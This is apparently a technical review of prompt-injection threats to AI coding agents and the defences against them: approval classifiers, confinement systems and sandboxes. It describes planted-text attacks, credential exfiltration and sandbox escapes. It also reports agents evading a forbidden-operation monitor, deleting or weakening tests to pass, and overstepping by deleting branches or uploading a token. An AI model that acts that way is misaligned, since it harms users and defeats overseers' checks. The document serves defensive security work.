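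The company tuned the classifier to catch overeager actions and mistakes because it had real examples of both. In one case, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared repository. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster.

Auto mode checks both what the agent reads and what it does. A probe scans tool outputs, including file contents, before they enter the context. If a passage looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe adds a warning, but the passage still reaches the model.

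The harness allows many actions without sending them to the classifier, including most file reads, edits inside the project folder and commands covered by a narrow rule the user has written. It suspends broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program, while auto mode is on. Most other actions go to the classifier. Its fast first stage gives a yes-or-no result and is biased towards blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about anything the first flags. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, an interactive session goes back to asking the user for approval.

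The classifier does not receive Claude's own messages, so Claude can't use them to argue for approval. It doesn't receive tool outputs either, which keeps most planted text away from it. If text on a web page leads Claude to try to send the user's secrets to a stranger, the classifier receives only the request to send them, which the user never asked for. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, the page that documents these settings, the classifier does receive the user's messages, most tool calls and the contents of CLAUDE.md. It therefore matters here too who wrote that instruction file.

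Hiding tool outputs from the classifier makes some commands harder to judge. If a user says "cancel my job" and Claude cancels a job by number, the classifier can't distinguish a number Claude looked up from one it guessed. It also can't judge a test run well, because its input includes the command but not the test files that a library's author supplied, and a person who reads the same command in a prompt has no more information.

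### False alarms and misses

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions before the March release.

| Test set | Error measured | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

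The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. The 17% figure matters most for ordinary use, but it is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes harm that nobody noticed.

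In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic called the 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

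Independent tests on vaguer requests produced far more errors. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests with a clear purpose but unclear limits. For example, it might be unclear which files a clean-up should cover. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond the intended limits. The classifier never reviewed edits inside the project, which made up more than a third of all the actions that changed something. Among the 160 actions it reviewed, it missed 70.3% of the excessive ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload.

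Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, used the same requests to study why classifiers fail on them. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions and blocked 19 of 52 authorised ones. Codex's classifier approved 78 of 84 out-of-scope actions, and the classifier in Qwen Code, a third agent, approved 28 of 35. None of the three blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones.

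However, 132 of those 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that nobody had stated. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files, and the answer key allowed it to delete only that user's own. The user would have known about this limit, which the classifier had no way to detect. Such knowledge is the main advantage a person has as an approver.

When the researchers added one statement of scope to each request, Claude Code's miss rate on the same actions fell from 67% to 8%, and its rate of wrongly blocked actions fell from 42% to 2%. (The 67% comes from a repeat of the original test, because the classifier's decisions vary between runs.) The agents also behaved better, proposing no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs. Real users would get worse results, because the researchers took the statements from the answer key. Still, adding one sentence about whose files the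 agent may delete helped more than the other remedies they tried.

One of those remedies was to replace the classifier with a stronger model. With Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because Opus refused every second-stage question, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134, so a low miss rate means little without the rate of wrongful blocks.

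### People and the classifier on the same commands

The August announcement compared human approvers with auto mode. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%).

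The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked only six that the classifier had allowed. Both therefore approved the remaining 110. A tester who reviewed only the commands the classifier allowed would have caught about 5% of its misses, though they might have paid more attention with so few prompts to review.

Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor result. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so most of them approved the command even when they were fresh. The test environment put none of their own files at risk, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work. The commands were also obviously dangerous, unlike the ambiguous cases in Ji and colleagues' test, which probably favoured the classifier.

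People did much better in a different experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Yan's figures imply that people who approved each action themselves blocked roughly 60% of the excessive ones, compared with about 54% for an automated reviewer and 40% for rules that participants had set in advance. But there were few prompts, they described everyday actions such as spending money or deleting something, and more than a third should have been refused. A programmer who answers dozens of requests to run shell commands, nearly all harmless, has a much harder job.

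The rules did worst mainly because participants postponed the decision. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved most of the excessive actions when asked.

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had already flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages don't measure how often ordinary sessions go wrong, because they cover only flagged ones. The result agrees with the experiment, but it can't show that auto mode caused the difference, because users chose their own mode and some may have kept manual approval because their work was riskier.

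To test the classifier on deliberate attacks, Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed.

### No successes in 72 scenarios

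Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, but 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode.

Approval explains little of the attacks' zero success rate in Claude Code's auto mode, because their average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even with permission checks switched off. That would be two attempts in 2,160 if the figure covers the same three models. The Codex figures are more informative about approval, because the rate there fell from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with Auto-review, though Codex's sandbox may account for some of the drop. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so none of them was adapted to the models under test.

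On 26 August, Rehberger reported that a targeted attack on Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode ran an attacker's code in three of five attempts in each of two set-ups and four of five in a third. Anthropic did not treat this as a vulnerability. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the company replied that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, and that the real boundary is operating-system isolation combined with control of outgoing network connections.

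The two results are compatible because Trajectory Labs measured a fixed collection of attacks, while Rehberger set out to defeat one product, as a determined attacker would. Fifteen runs of one researcher's attacks can't give a general success rate, but they show that the rate for a capable attacker isn't zero.

Rehberger finds Anthropic's messages hard to reconcile, and Crosley thinks the reply was honest but that Anthropic should not have marketed the zero as a property of the product. Crosley seems right. The documentation warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", but the company's staff had been less careful. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) quotes Cat Wu of Anthropic as saying that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Writing less than three weeks before Rehberger published, Willison agreed that auto mode was better than constant prompts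 but asked for independent confirmation of the injection results.

### A safeguard and a security boundary

A safeguard makes a harmful action less likely to run, while a security boundary limits what the action can reach if it is wrongly approved. Anthropic draws this distinction in its documentation, where permission modes control whether Claude asks before acting, and the sandbox and other forms of isolation limit what the action can touch. If a classifier approves a malicious script, as both companies' classifiers did in Friendly Fire, the script still can't steal credentials from a machine that has none.

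A classifier that approves commands is more dependable against accidents than against attackers. An agent that deletes the wrong branch by accident isn't trying to evade the classifier, so the average miss rate is a fair guide to how often such mistakes get through. An attacker looks for the cases the classifier misses, which makes that rate a worse guide to how often attacks get through.

Agents sometimes work around a check even when no attacker is involved. Crosley cites EvasionBench, a set of 50 tasks that each require an operation a monitor forbids. Given three tries, agents that knew about the monitor attempted to evade it in up to 98% of cases and succeeded in up to 88%. The only pressure on them was to finish the task. Auto mode tells a blocked agent to find a safer path and not to route around the block, but this works only if the model follows the instruction.

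A user who needs a firm limit should set it in the harness. If she tells Claude not to push her changes, the classifier treats that as a reason to block a push, but the limit can be lost when a long conversation is summarised. A deny rule in her settings applies in every mode, but it matches only the commands she named, so it can't replace isolation.

Human approval is most useful for the few decisions that depend on something only the user knows, such as whose files an agent may delete. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, but they show that people read and refuse when a question is about the work as a whole. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and the testers' results suggest doing so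 before they have answered fifty prompts in a session.

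## Designs that assume the agent has been misled

Model training and approval classifiers are meant to stop an attacker from steering the agent into a harmful action. Confinement, an older approach in computer security, assumes that the attacker has already taken control of a program and limits what that program can reach. Researchers published several designs in 2026 that apply confinement to coding agents. Depending on the design, the limit applies to the actions each agent may take, the exact file an action touches, or the requests that running programs make to the operating system.

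### Permission stored outside the conversation

Bouras and colleagues built CapScope, an addition to the open-source harness Pi. They trust the developer's own input and the harness. They assume the attacker may control anything the model reads from the repository but can't alter the harness.

Before the agent reads any file contents, a separate model call receives only the developer's request and the project's file names. It predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code checks this prediction, then fixes it as the limit on what the agent may use throughout the task. Text the agent reads later can change the model's requests but not the harness's limits. However, the file names also come from the repository, and the researchers did not test misleading ones.

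Each permission, called a capability, is a pair $(e, \varphi)$. Here $e$ is a type of effect (Read, Write or Exec) and $\varphi$ is a test on the details, such as whether a path lies inside the source folder. The harness carries out a proposed tool call $(t, \mathbf{a})$ only if the agent that made it holds a capability for which

$$\mathit{eff}(t) = e \quad \text{and} \quad \varphi(\mathbf{a}) \text{ is true.}$$

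CapScope also divides the work among several agents. An orchestrator plans the repair, a runner runs the tests, a patcher edits the code and a verifier runs the tests again. When the orchestrator delegates a step, it proposes a set of permissions $C'$ for the new agent, and the harness grants only those that fit under the ceiling $D$:

$$\Sigma_{\text{sub}} = \{c' \in C' \mid c' \preceq c \text{ for some } c \in D\}$$

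The symbol $\preceq$ means that $c'$ has the same type of effect as $c$ and is no broader.

In the login-module example, the patcher has permission to edit source files, so a harmless repair goes through. The runner, which reads the poisoned test output, has no write permission, so the harness blocks its attempt to replace the signing key. The harness would also block a command that contacts an outside server unless the task's permitted commands include it. But it checks only the commands the agent issues. A permitted test run can execute project code that opens its own connection, so Bouras and colleagues say the harness still needs a sandbox.

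The CapScope evaluation used five small Python repairs, with text planted in a README, an AGENTS.md file, a skill, a source comment or the test output. The text contained a request for a plausible but unnecessary action, such as running one of the project's own utilities. Each permission configuration was run 75 times.

| Permissions | Planted action took effect | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
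| No limits | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy for the task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed list hardly helped because the planted actions looked like normal project work. The shared policy had to let every agent edit source files so that one of them could make the repair. Under CapScope, the model still attempted the planted action in 34 runs, so most of the protection evidently came from the harness.

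All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md. Bouras and colleagues explain that a new agent can receive more permissions than its step needs, and that planted text can influence how the orchestrator describes the step, which in turn affects which permissions the agent gets.

CapScope more than doubled the mean time, partly because misled agents kept retrying the blocked action. In two of the seven failed repairs, the predicted ceiling left out the write permission the patcher needed. Such omissions would probably be more common on larger jobs, where it is harder to predict which files the agent will touch. The experiment also used only one model, and none of the planted actions involved the network.

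### Permission for the file itself

A policy usually refers to files by name, but a name can point to an unexpected file. Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, argues that many published attacks on coding agents share this weakness, where a check approves a name and a later step connects it to a different file or program. In one case, six coding assistants asked users to approve a change to a project file that was actually a link to a file in the user's home folder, and the approval prompts showed only the link's name.

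Commey's system, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), assumes that the attacker has gone beyond misleading the model and controls the agent's entire program and any code it runs. The attacker may also have prepared files in the project folder beforehand. Commey trusts the operating system's core (the kernel) and its sandbox, the person who writes the policy, the person who reviews requests, and a small program called the broker. The agent runs in a sandbox called a cell and can change files, start programs or use the network only by sending requests to the broker.

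When the agent asks to edit a file, the broker checks the request's signature, follows any links to the real file and compares that file with the policy. As it makes the change, it checks that the file is still the one it approved. An ordinary source file matches no restriction, so a harmless edit goes through. If the file probably holds credentials or other tools would run it automatically, the broker holds the request for a person to review. The person sees which file the request would really affect. An approval covers only that request and file, works once and expires after ten minutes.

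Only the broker can open network connections. It refuses any address the policy doesn't list, checks the new address if a server redirects it, and scans outgoing requests for text that looks like a credential. Programs it starts for the agent, including tests, have no network access. This closes the gap CapScope leaves when a permitted test run executes hostile code.

Commey tested ZTAC with 74 scripted attacks, ten of which recreated publicly disclosed incidents. All 74 succeeded against an agent with no limits, and 56 succeeded against an agent restricted by a list of permitted tools and a typical command sandbox. Against ZTAC, two succeeded, the broker held 14 for review, and the system blocked the other 58.

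The comparison with the typical sandbox is somewhat unfair. Of the 56 attacks it failed to stop, 21 targeted request signatures, approvals or the agent's own process, which that sandbox isn't designed to protect. Without those categories, the typical sandbox still failed to stop 35 of 53 attacks, while ZTAC failed to stop 2. The outcome of the 14 held attacks depends on the reviewer. If the reviewer approved everything, up to 16 of the 74 attacks could succeed, and the testers in Anthropic's approval study stopped few of the dangerous commands they saw.

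ZTAC adds about 4 milliseconds to a request and 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds to the programs Commey measured, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond. Its greater drawback is that it prevents an agent from doing some work. With ZTAC in place, 43 of 46 single operations succeeded, but only four of seven longer workflows did. One failure was a build that needed to start another program, which ZTAC forbids but many real projects do when building their software. Commey wrote both the defence and the attacks, and tested them on one small project without a real agent.

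### Judging what a running program does

In *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026), a model decides the cases that fixed rules don't cover. The system pauses each relevant system call before the kernel carries it out. System calls are the requests a running program makes to the kernel to open a file, start another program or use the network. Joos and Pradel trust the user, the harness, the kernel, the installed system tools and the company that supplies the model. The attacker may add text to the prompt, provide a malicious tool, leave a script on the machine or poison the repository.

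AgentBouncer first looks for an earlier decision on the same request, then checks a list of 60 generally harmless kinds of access. If neither decides the request, and no earlier approval covers the whole folder, a model called the arbiter decides. The arbiter receives the user's task, the current tool call and the agent's stated reason for the call. It judges whether the request is safe and whether the task needs it. The less necessary the request seems, the more certain the arbiter must be that it is safe.

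When the agent edits a source file to fix a bug, the write fits the task, so the arbiter should allow it. AgentBouncer then reuses that decision for later edits to the file. Network traffic must pass through a proxy, which gives the arbiter the full address and content of ordinary web requests. In one test, a malicious program read a system configuration file and tried to send it to an unrelated server. The arbiter allowed the read in three of four versions of the attack but blocked the upload in all four.

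Unlike auto mode's classifier, AgentBouncer checks each effect of a test run individually. Joos and Pradel combined 340 attacks with real programming tasks and found that AgentBouncer reduced the attack success rate from 99.41% to 10.59%. When the malicious code was in the repository and ran during tests or imports, much as in the CIPR benchmark, the rate fell from 100% to 7.06%.

With no attack present, the agent completed 72.94% of its tasks with AgentBouncer and 71.47% without it. AgentBouncer increased the average time per task from 60 to 108 seconds and the average cost by about a third of a cent. Each task produced about 28,000 decisions, of which about eight reached the arbiter.

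Without the arbiter, the fixed list stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 8.24% of its tasks. Joos and Pradel conclude that fixed rules don't work for varied programming tasks. However, their list did not let the agent write to the repository, which nearly every repair requires. CapScope completed most of its repairs under permissions set in advance, so adding write access to the fixed list might let the agent complete many more tasks.

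The arbiter is also a model that can make mistakes, so it shares some of an approval classifier's weaknesses. Attacks that placed text in the user's task succeeded 14.12% of the time, twice the rate of the other attacks, although mostly through actions that weren't clearly harmful. Joos and Pradel adapted the attacks from an existing collection, so the results don't show how the arbiter would perform against someone who had studied it.

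### Sandboxes in current products

Vendors' own sandboxes are simpler. The table shows the defaults that Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub document.

| Agent | On by default | Files | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's command sandbox | No | Commands can read most of the computer and write to the project and temporary folders | No domains allowed at first; the user or classifier can approve them |
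| Codex on the user's machine | Yes | Commands can read almost anywhere and write to the project folder | None |
| Codex in the cloud | Yes | The agent works in OpenAI's container, away from the user's files | Available during set-up, then off |
| Copilot cloud agent's firewall | Yes | Not covered by the firewall | GitHub's own hosts and a list of sites for downloading dependencies |

In its reply to Rehberger, Anthropic called isolation the real boundary, yet it leaves Claude Code's sandbox off by default. The sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude's file tools follow separate permission rules, and local MCP servers and hooks run with the user's full access. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. Claude may also ask to retry a failed command outside the sandbox, though the user can switch that off. Anthropic says the command sandbox alone is not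 sufficient for fully unattended work and suggests running it inside a container or virtual machine.

Subagents in Claude Code share the sandbox settings of the session that started them. A subagent that only runs tests therefore has the same sandbox limits as one that edits code, which CapScope is meant to avoid.

OpenAI applies Codex's sandbox to every command from the start, including any programs the command launches. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a read-only profile, which would suit a first look at a library from an unknown author. Users can also write their own profiles that block particular files and list permitted domains.

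When the firewall blocks a request from Copilot, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request that shows maintainers the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. But GitHub says the firewall has "important limitations" and applies only to certain processes. Since April, administrators have been able to set firewall rules for a whole organisation, according to GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026).

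Central settings help because many developers will never configure a sandbox themselves. Gore (2026), in *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, packaged a sandbox and other controls into a harness that installs with one command. The controls worked as well in the harness as when installed directly on commercial agents. The 23 tests checked only whether each control functioned at a basic level, so they provide little evidence of how well it would withstand a capable attacker.

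### Secrets and permitted destinations

A sandbox protects secrets much better if they are never inside it. Commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read credential files elsewhere on the computer unless the user lists them as protected. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt with a theft hidden among routine steps. Claude sent out the employee's credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the user, there was nothing unusual for model training or classifiers to catch. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network connections would have stopped the theft.

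Developers can keep secrets from the agent without giving up the work that requires them. For cloud sessions, OpenAI makes secrets available during set-up and removes them before the agent starts. Claude Code has an option that gives commands a placeholder instead of a credential. Its proxy inserts the real credential only when a request goes to an approved server, so a program can log in without holding the credential itself.

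Permitted destinations are harder to secure. Both attacks that succeeded against ZTAC sent a secret to a server on the permitted list, in a form that the scanner did not recognise. Anthropic had a similar failure in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. Cowork's network rules allowed connections to Anthropic's own service, which it needs to function. Outside researchers reported a case in which a planted file led Claude to upload the user's files through that service to an attacker's account.

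Anthropic's network rules had worked as written. The company now regards allowing a domain as allowing everything that domain offers, and Cowork's proxy accepts only requests that carry the session's own token. Copilot's firewall leaves a similar opening because it always allows GitHub's hosts, and in the Comment and Control attacks the agents published the stolen credentials on GitHub.

### Edits that take effect later

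An agent that repairs code has to change files, and those files remain after the sandbox closes. Eight of Commey's attacks planted a file for another program, such as a code editor, to run later. All eight succeeded against the typical command sandbox, while ZTAC blocked three and held five for review. ZTAC relies on a list of files that common tools run automatically, so it misses files run by tools the list doesn't cover. Claude Code's sandbox also stops commands from changing certain editor, git and Claude Code settings.

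No such list can cover a project's tests and build scripts, because editing them is often the agent's job. If a misled agent adds harmful code to a test, the programmer may run it the next day, giving it full access to her machine. Under CapScope, the patcher must be able to edit source files, so planted text could still mislead the patcher itself into changing the signing key. Joos and Pradel accept that their arbiter may also miss code that causes harm only after the session.

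Copilot's cloud agent has some protection if it is misled. According to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, it can submit code only to its own branches, and CI workflows don't run until someone with write access approves them. The person who requested the work can't approve the resulting pull request. These limits give people a chance to catch a harmful edit, though they may still miss it.

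### The doubt about sandboxes

The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* expresses doubt about sandboxes because an attacker who gets code to run inside one could identify the type of sandbox and use a flaw in it to get out.

The three experiments can't refute this because each assumes that its own enforcement works. Commey leaves flaws in the kernel and its sandbox out of scope, Joos and Pradel trust the kernel, and Bouras and colleagues trust the harness. Their low attack rates show how much confinement helps when it works, but not how often a skilled attacker could break it.

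Other evidence supports the institute's concern. Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC while building and testing it, and seven involved the confusion between names and files that ZTAC was meant to prevent. In Anthropic's experience, established isolation software had been dependable, but the company's own proxy failed in the Cowork case. Commey also cites seven sandbox escapes. Most left the sandbox intact and relied on another tool to run a planted file later. These cases suggest that the newer parts around a sandbox, and the tools left outside it, deserve at least as much attention as the isolation itself.

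Confinement can also stop an attack before the attacker can try to escape. ZTAC's broker runs only programs from a list fixed in advance, so it would not have started the planted program in Friendly Fire. Keeping agents away from untrusted code, as the institute recommends, wouldn't remove the need for isolation, because a person who runs a stranger's tests by hand executes the same code and also needs a sandbox.

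## What a threat model for agent-read code must state

To choose between defences, a developer has to know who could have written the material, what reads it and what that reader can do. For example, a sandbox would have limited the planted program in Friendly Fire. But Codex's sandbox did not restrict the git query that the harness itself ran at startup, and no sandbox can stop an automated reviewer from leaving a flaw out of its report.

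### Seven cases side by side

| Case | Who supplied the material | What read it | Authority it gained | Effect | Control that would have mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly Fire | Someone who had tampered with a library | Agents asked to test its security | Commands on the user's machine | The planted program ran | Read-only tools for the review, a disposable machine for the tests |
| GitInject | An outsider submitting a pull request | The harness, which loaded it as guidance, and the reviewing agent | The CI job's credentials and the project's voice | Stolen credentials, reviews that omitted a flaw | Instruction files from the main branch only, and few tools |
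| Startup flaws | Whoever prepared the project folder | Git, when the harness called it | The user's full privileges | A program ran, in some tools before the trust prompt | Safe settings in every git call, and a disposable machine |
| Hidden text on GitHub | Strangers filing issues and pull requests | Maintainers' triage and review agents | Whatever the workflow gave the agent | Unknown in real projects; one of five models obeyed some attacks in a replay | Hidden text only from project members, no shell or secrets for triage |
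| CIPR | A contributor whose change had been accepted | The test runner or installer, and often the agent | Any command in the test container | A system file left the machine | No secrets or open network where the code runs |
| Auto mode | A user with a vague request, or an attacker | The approval classifier | Approval in the user's place | Some excessive commands ran | A clear statement of scope, and isolation |
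| CapScope, ZTAC and AgentBouncer | Researchers acting as attackers | Agents, or scripts standing in for one | Only what the surrounding software allowed | Most attacks failed | The limits themselves |

The last column is a judgement, and not all of its controls have been tested against the attack in the same row. For example, Isbarov and colleagues tried deleting Markdown files from the checkout but not loading them from the main branch.

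The reader was not always a language model, so a better model would have changed nothing in the startup cases and might have made little difference in some of the CIPR runs.

### Three routes from a file to an action

A repository can cause an action in three ways, and most defences cover only some of them. Its text can steer the model into proposing the action. It can contain code that runs because the user's task calls for it, as when an agent runs the tests. Its settings can also name a program that the harness executes, perhaps before the model has received any input.

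| Defence | Text that steers the model | Code run during the task | Settings the harness executes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to distrust file contents | Fewer successes | Little help once the user has asked for the code to run | No help |
| A written security rule | More than halved obedience in one experiment | No clear effect in CIPR | No help |
| Approval of each command | Can catch the resulting command | Shows the command but not what the tests do | No tool call to approve |
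| Trust prompt | No help once the user accepts | No help once the user accepts | Helps if nothing runs first and the user declines |
| Sandbox for the agent's commands | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Misses programs the harness starts outside it |
| Whole harness on a disposable machine | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |

A vendor's score for resisting prompt injection is therefore a poor guide to the other two columns. GPT-6 Astra, for example, resisted planted text far better than it resisted attackers' scripts.

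The disposable machine protects against the most threats, but not all of them. The harness needs a key to call its model, so the machine holds at least one credential unless a proxy outside it adds the key to each request. The agent can also still send back a false report.

An attack can also use more than one route. Friendly Fire needed both text recommending the program and an agent that would execute it, so blocking either step would have stopped it. The code in CIPR needed no persuasive text, so a team could fix the README problem completely and remain just as exposed when its agent runs the tests.

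The closest thing to an official threat model for this setting is the *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes widely used security guidance. The cheat sheet lists five sources of danger: repository content, MCP servers, "rules files" (instruction files), the agent itself, and agents in CI workflows. OWASP includes the Claude Code settings folder among the files to protect, but the list has no separate entry for project settings that a harness executes at startup. A team that starts from this list should add one.

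### Eight things to write down

A usable threat model for agent-read code needs these entries:

1. The assets, including the honesty of the agent's verdict.
2. Everyone who could have written each input.
3. The files that the harness treats as instructions, and where it gets them.
4. The agent's tools, credentials and network reach.
5. The moment when somebody grants trust, and what the grant covers.
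6. What the defender assumes about the language model.
7. Where the agent's output goes, and who or what acts on it.
8. The changes that would make the document out of date.

Most teams would think of credentials and source code as assets. Dehghantanha adds trustworthy logs, since an attacker may try to cover their tracks, and money, since an attacker may aim to run up the owner's bill. The agent's verdict on the code it reviews is an asset that is easier to forget. The nearest category in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) is "human-agent trust exploitation", illustrated with polished explanations that led people to approve harmful actions. Gore built a threat model for coding agents from the same ten risks but left this one out, because a researcher working alone can't realistically simulate being deceived by his own agent. That was reasonable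 for his experiment, but a team that borrowed his list would have no entry for a misleading review.

For each input, the threat model should name everyone who could have written it, because the usual author may not be the dangerous one. A README on the main branch comes from the maintainers and anyone whose changes they have merged. Test output comes from all those people and from whoever wrote any dependency that prints something, as users of jqwik discovered. Dehghantanha's classes of adversary are a useful check on this list. They include outside attackers, malicious content providers, people who compromise a component, insiders, and services that an attacker has taken over.

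#### Instruction files

The threat model must state which branch the harness reads instruction files from. OWASP advises teams to review changes to these files as strictly as changes to CI workflows, and not to let outsiders modify them without a security review. This protects the merged version, but in the GitInject attacks the harness loaded the outsider's version while the pull request was still waiting for review, so the review would have come too late.

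The threat model should also state how much authority the file gets. Dehghantanha counts the system prompt as part of the trusted computing base, the components whose compromise undermines the security of everything else. A harness that puts AGENTS.md into the system context, as opencode does, therefore extends that base to everyone who can edit the file.

Instruction files also carry influence from one session to the next. OWASP calls them a persistence mechanism and points out that the agent itself can modify them, so a misled agent could leave text in one that affects every later session. Gore set aside memory poisoning on the grounds that a coding agent on one machine has no long-term store such as a document index. The threat model should still cover that risk, even if the product has no feature called "memory".

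#### Authority and the moment of trust

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, repeats a suggestion from an online discussion that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. A stranger can read a public repository and comment on it, so an agent that reads the stranger's text should be able to do only those things.

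The rule is strict and would prohibit many existing workflows, but it gives developers a definite standard for checking a list of permissions. It works less well for verdicts, because a maintainer gives more weight to a comment from the project's own reviewer than to the same words from a stranger, and no permission setting accounts for that difference.

The entry on trust should state who approved what, when, and what would cancel the approval. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the NCSC and agencies in the United States, Canada and New Zealand, recommends checking permissions on every request, not only at startup, because an attacker can exploit a stale approval. For coding agents, the same problem arises when a user trusts a folder and its contents later change, or installs a reviewed plugin but receives different code. OWASP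 recommends keeping a copy of the approved tool definitions and comparing later versions with it.

The six agencies also want designers or operators, not the AI system, to decide which actions need a person's approval. Auto mode only partly fits this, because a model judges most of the actions that Anthropic's fixed rules don't cover.

#### Assumptions about the language model

David C argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. A language model can't separate commands from data as a database can. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises developers to limit what it can do when misled, using safeguards that don't depend on a model. Dehghantanha likewise tells operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

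This worst-case assumption needn't decide every design question, and it could be too pessimistic for models that now resist nearly every attack in a fixed test. A developer can rely on the measured resistance when a mistake would be easy to undo, and assume the worst case when a mistake would publish a release or expose a key. David C adds that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

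Official advice differs somewhat on filters. OWASP suggests tools that flag suspicious patterns in repository content, and the six agencies recommend prompt injection filters. David C warns against blocking known phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack endlessly. In Nakibly and Babo's census, nearly everything the phrase search found was a false alarm, which is another reason for doubt. A filter may still stop careless attackers, but the rest of the threat model shouldn't depend on it.

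#### Output and revision

OWASP describes a common failure in which a reviewer of an agent's work concentrates on the change she asked for and misses edits to CI settings, dependency lists or unrelated tests. Agents also sometimes make a failing test suite pass by deleting tests or weakening what they check, so passing tests are poor evidence when the same agent could edit them. The threat model should therefore list everything that uses the agent's output. A person may read it, a merge rule may count it as an approval, or another agent may take it as input, in which case OWASP says to treat it as untrusted. Even displaying a comment can be risky, because images and links in it may send private data to an outside server.

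A threat model can become wrong even if the project doesn't change. The new default for auto mode, the new source of Copilot's review instructions and the return of Claude Code's startup flaw could each have made one wrong in 2026. Vendors don't announce every change like these, so it makes sense to set regular review dates as well as a list of events that trigger a review.

### The state of official guidance

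OWASP (2026) released its latest list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models on 3 August. Prompt injection is first and excessive agency, meaning more power or independence than the job needs, is third (SC Media, *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*). Excessive agency had been sixth. Prompt injection kept first place even though reported incidents are limited (Infosecurity Magazine, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*), and the census also found few attacks. The ranking combines expert judgement with incident data, so a high place on it doesn't mean that an attack on any particular project is likely.

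In September, OWASP (2026) announced that it had taken over the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to help developers enforce limits while an agent runs. Steve Wilson, who founded the Top 10 list, said people securing AI should assume it will sometimes be fooled and put enforceable controls on what it can access and do.

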